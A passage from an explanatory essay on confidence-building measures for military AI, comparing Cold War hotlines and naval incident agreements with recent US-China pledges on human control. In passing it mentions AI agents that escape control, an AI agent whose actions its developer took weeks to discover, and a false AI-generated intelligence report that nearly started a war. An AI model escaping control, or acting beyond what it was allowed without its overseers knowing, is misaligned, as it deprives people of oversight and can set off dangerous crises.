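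The hotline's best-known use came during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, in what Israel called a case of mistaken identity, and American carrier aircraft took off towards the war zone. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, Moscow might have taken them for an American intervention on Israel's side. War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defence policy, notes that Washington used the line again in the 1973 war, and that President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election.

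The second was an agreement of September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war. It required each side to:

- maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons
- notify the other at once of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of nuclear war, and try to make the weapon harmless
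- notify the other at once if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war
- announce planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

The agreement created no inspections. Its record is hard to judge because no stray nuclear weapon ever tested its main duty. The false alarm at NORAD in November 1979 came closer to a test, but Brezhnev wrote to Carter about it after reading the news. Whether Washington had to notify him was arguable, because the agreement mentioned unidentified objects and interference, while this alarm came from a fault in NORAD's own computers. A modern version would have to explicitly cover errors in a state's own software.

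The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 was the most practical of the three. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* had collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required ships to stay far enough apart to avoid collisions, to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together, and not to aim guns or missiles at each other in mock attacks. Pilots could not stage mock attacks on ships. The two navies also met every year to review incidents and complaints.

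In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s may have helped, but the agreement also lasted through the much worse relations of the early 1980s. It did not prevent deliberate acts, such as in February 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

The agreement left most distances to the judgement of captains. Soviet negotiators had wanted a fixed minimum, but the Americans refused. This worked because both navies had experienced seamen, but "far enough apart to avoid a collision" is hard to turn into an instruction for a boat without a crew. An agreement for autonomous vessels would need more exact rules. It could also require every armed boat to recognise new signals, such as one that means "I am rescuing people". That signal would have prevented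 the burst of gunfire in the rescue example, although an attacker might send it to get close.

### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

Current agreements on military AI are much vaguer than the agreements of 1971 and 1972. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks.

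That sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. Software could still report the attack, estimate its size, draft the options and recommend one, as long as a person decided whether to use the weapons. Perimeter would arguably have met this standard, because a few officers in a bunker had to launch the rockets. The statement excluded the machine in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey, which would have fired without human approval.

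Two governments with similar doubts about full automation could easily agree to the statement, but it did not bind the states that Horowitz thinks might be more tempted to automate, such as North Korea. Breaking Defense (2025) carried a proposal that Washington and Beijing bring in the other nuclear powers and work out how to implement and verify the statement. It noted that France and the United Kingdom had made similar statements.

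The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025, demanding that humans keep control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). This covers the warning and communication links as well as the final decision. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.

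Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had already said in some form that humans would stay in control of nuclear use. They may have objected to the resolution's wider scope, since promising that a president will make the decision does not commit a government to supervising every program in the network. The resolution also looked forward to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which nuclear powers are usually reluctant to endorse. Such resolutions are not binding, so the 118 states in favour took on no legal duty.

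On the same day, the Assembly voted by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on AI in the military domain. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. The United States and Russia also voted against the October 2026 proposal for talks on autonomous weapons, which most countries supported. Large majorities show what most states want, but how well a control works depends mainly on the states building the systems.

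New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, did not address AI and expired in February 2026. Its inspections and data exchanges had given each side some knowledge of the other's forces, but the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Without such knowledge, a government has to rely more on satellite images, other intelligence and the software that interprets them.

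In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The Egyptian outlet Elbalad reports that the leaders set no timetable for binding talks on cutting their arsenals. The Global Times article calls three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia.

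### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The newest measure is closer to the hotline than to a treaty. After Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both official texts, which differ slightly. The American text refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. The governments also promised another exchange, "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

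The announcements omitted most of the details that made the 1971 agreement usable. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, notes that they gave no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents it covers or what information the two sides will share. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

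The US-China channel may not be meant for military accidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the preparations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place in September as part of the trade talks. According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Bessent expected later sessions to cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

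These are sensible subjects to begin with because neither government gains from a runaway agent or a terrorist with a pathogen, so they give up little by cooperating. Lamberth and Scharre recommend easy agreements to build the habit of cooperation. But the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked through naval officers who understood ships. If North's boat fires by mistake, a finance ministry will probably learn the reason later than most other parts of the government.

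On 10 November, Bessent described a broader purpose for the dialogue, saying it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether their conversation was the promised exchange or officials also held a separate session that month. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

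The next day Bessent announced something more specific, but he described it in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he first said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Only the first version would cover a single burst of fire from a patrol boat, the kind of small incident a government might need to explain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in the written statements from the talks, so there is no text to settle which version is right.

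"Involved" could also mean as little as an officer approving a long list of targets in a few minutes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without rules defining which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

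Unofficial talks are one place to write such scenarios, because the participants do not commit their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* by Melanie Sisson of Brookings. In *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), Sisson and a Chinese counterpart, Jiang, set out an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. A shared list of acceptable and unacceptable uses would specify what "human control" means, which the presidents' statements do not. Each side would still need a way to tell whether the other was keeping to the list, which is a harder problem.

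### The measures compared

The table sets the main measures against the four objectives of 2020. A dash means that a measure does little for that objective.

| Measure | Stability | Safety | Legality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules | – | – | Protected merchant crews | Collapsed in both world wars |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | – | – | Bans a cruel injury | Has held, at little cost to armies |
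| Hotline, 1963 | Lets leaders explain an act | – | – | Leaders used it in several crises |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Warns the rival of an accident | Requires safeguards | – | Main duty never tested |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Fewer mock attacks to misread | Fewer collisions | Builds on the law of navigation | Lasted, and incidents fell |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Rejects automatic nuclear launch | – | – | Easy to keep, impossible to check |
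| Assembly resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Covers warning systems too | Demands oversight | Not binding | Six nuclear-armed states opposed it |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Could correct a misreading | Could spread news of faults | – | Terms undefined |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Keeps people in major operations | – | – | Unwritten |
| Rules for autonomous vessels (proposed) | Makes boats easier for rivals to predict | Fewer collisions | Could support precautions | Visible, but an update can undo it |

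The Incidents at Sea Agreement has the best record of the agreements in the table. It involved only two parties, regulated conduct that both could see, and let each navy keep all its ships. A version for autonomous vessels would share most of these advantages, though more countries would have to join as they bought such vessels.

### The case against hotlines and pledges

Sceptics have good evidence that communication channels can fail in a crisis. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks, including meetings on safety at sea, to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In 2023 Chinese officials did not take American calls about a suspected Chinese spy balloon. A government that sees contact as a reward for good behaviour will withdraw it in a crisis. Chinese critics have also argued that safety arrangements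 encourage American forces to operate closer to China by making such operations less dangerous.

Even when a government receives a message, it may not reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia and other countries. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile, and by most accounts President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. The sender may also know too little, as when OpenAI took weeks to discover what its own agent had done in Australia.

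A hotline message may also be false. In December 1979 Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter publicly called this untrue. A government that had ordered an attack could use an AI incident channel to blame its software, and its rival would have no quick way to check.

Pledges are even harder to check. If a state secretly let software launch its missiles, its rivals might never find out. War on the Rocks adds that governments can easily abandon voluntary measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. It also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Two governments could meet every few months and announce each time that humans must stay in control, yet make no changes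 to their weapons.

### What a message can do without verification

These objections are not decisive, because a channel can be useful even when the receiver does not trust the sender. The receiver can often check a message by watching what happens next. When Johnson told Kosygin in 1967 where the aircraft were going, Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could see whether the aircraft went there and then turned back.

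The same would be true of North's boats. South learns little if North only says that the software failed, but South can check a statement that all 40 boats will turn north at ten o'clock and stay beyond a certain line. A government that had planned to attack could also send this message, but it would then have to withdraw its boats or be caught lying within the hour.

Whether South should wait to check if an attack was an accident depends on how much harm the delay could do. Suppose that retaliating for an accident would do South 20 units of harm, while waiting an hour after a deliberate attack would do it 2. South should then wait if it thinks the chance of an accident is above about 9 per cent, so it can hold its fire even if it deeply distrusts North. But if its missiles are exposed and an hour's delay could do it 200 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent. Hardly any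 message from a rival could make South that confident. A channel is therefore most useful to states whose forces can survive a first strike, and it is a poor substitute for making those forces survivable.

The case for unverified pledges is weaker. An officer who opposes an automatic launch system can cite his president's public promise against such systems. War on the Rocks also suggests that once rivals share expectations about normal behaviour, a departure from them can serve as an early warning. This depends on rivals being able to see the behaviour, so it works for boats and troop movements but hardly for software inside a nuclear command post.

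War on the Rocks also mentions a case in which a working channel between the United States and China might have helped. In the spring of 2026, during the American campaign in Iran, a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the two countries. The public does not know who believed the report or what they were about to do, so it cannot judge how close the countries came to war. A question to Beijing might have exposed the error without either side revealing any code.

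To be useful in such a case, the channel would need terms more like those of 1971. The two governments could list the events that require a call, such as a weapon that fires without an order, an agent that enters the other side's military network, or a warning system that reports an attack because of a fault. They could name the officers who must answer at any hour, and test the line regularly with messages that nobody could mistake for a real alert. China could agree to all of this without accepting inspections or any limit on its forces. NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) reports that observers expect Trump and Xi to meet at the G20 summit in December, which would give them another chance to put such terms in writing.
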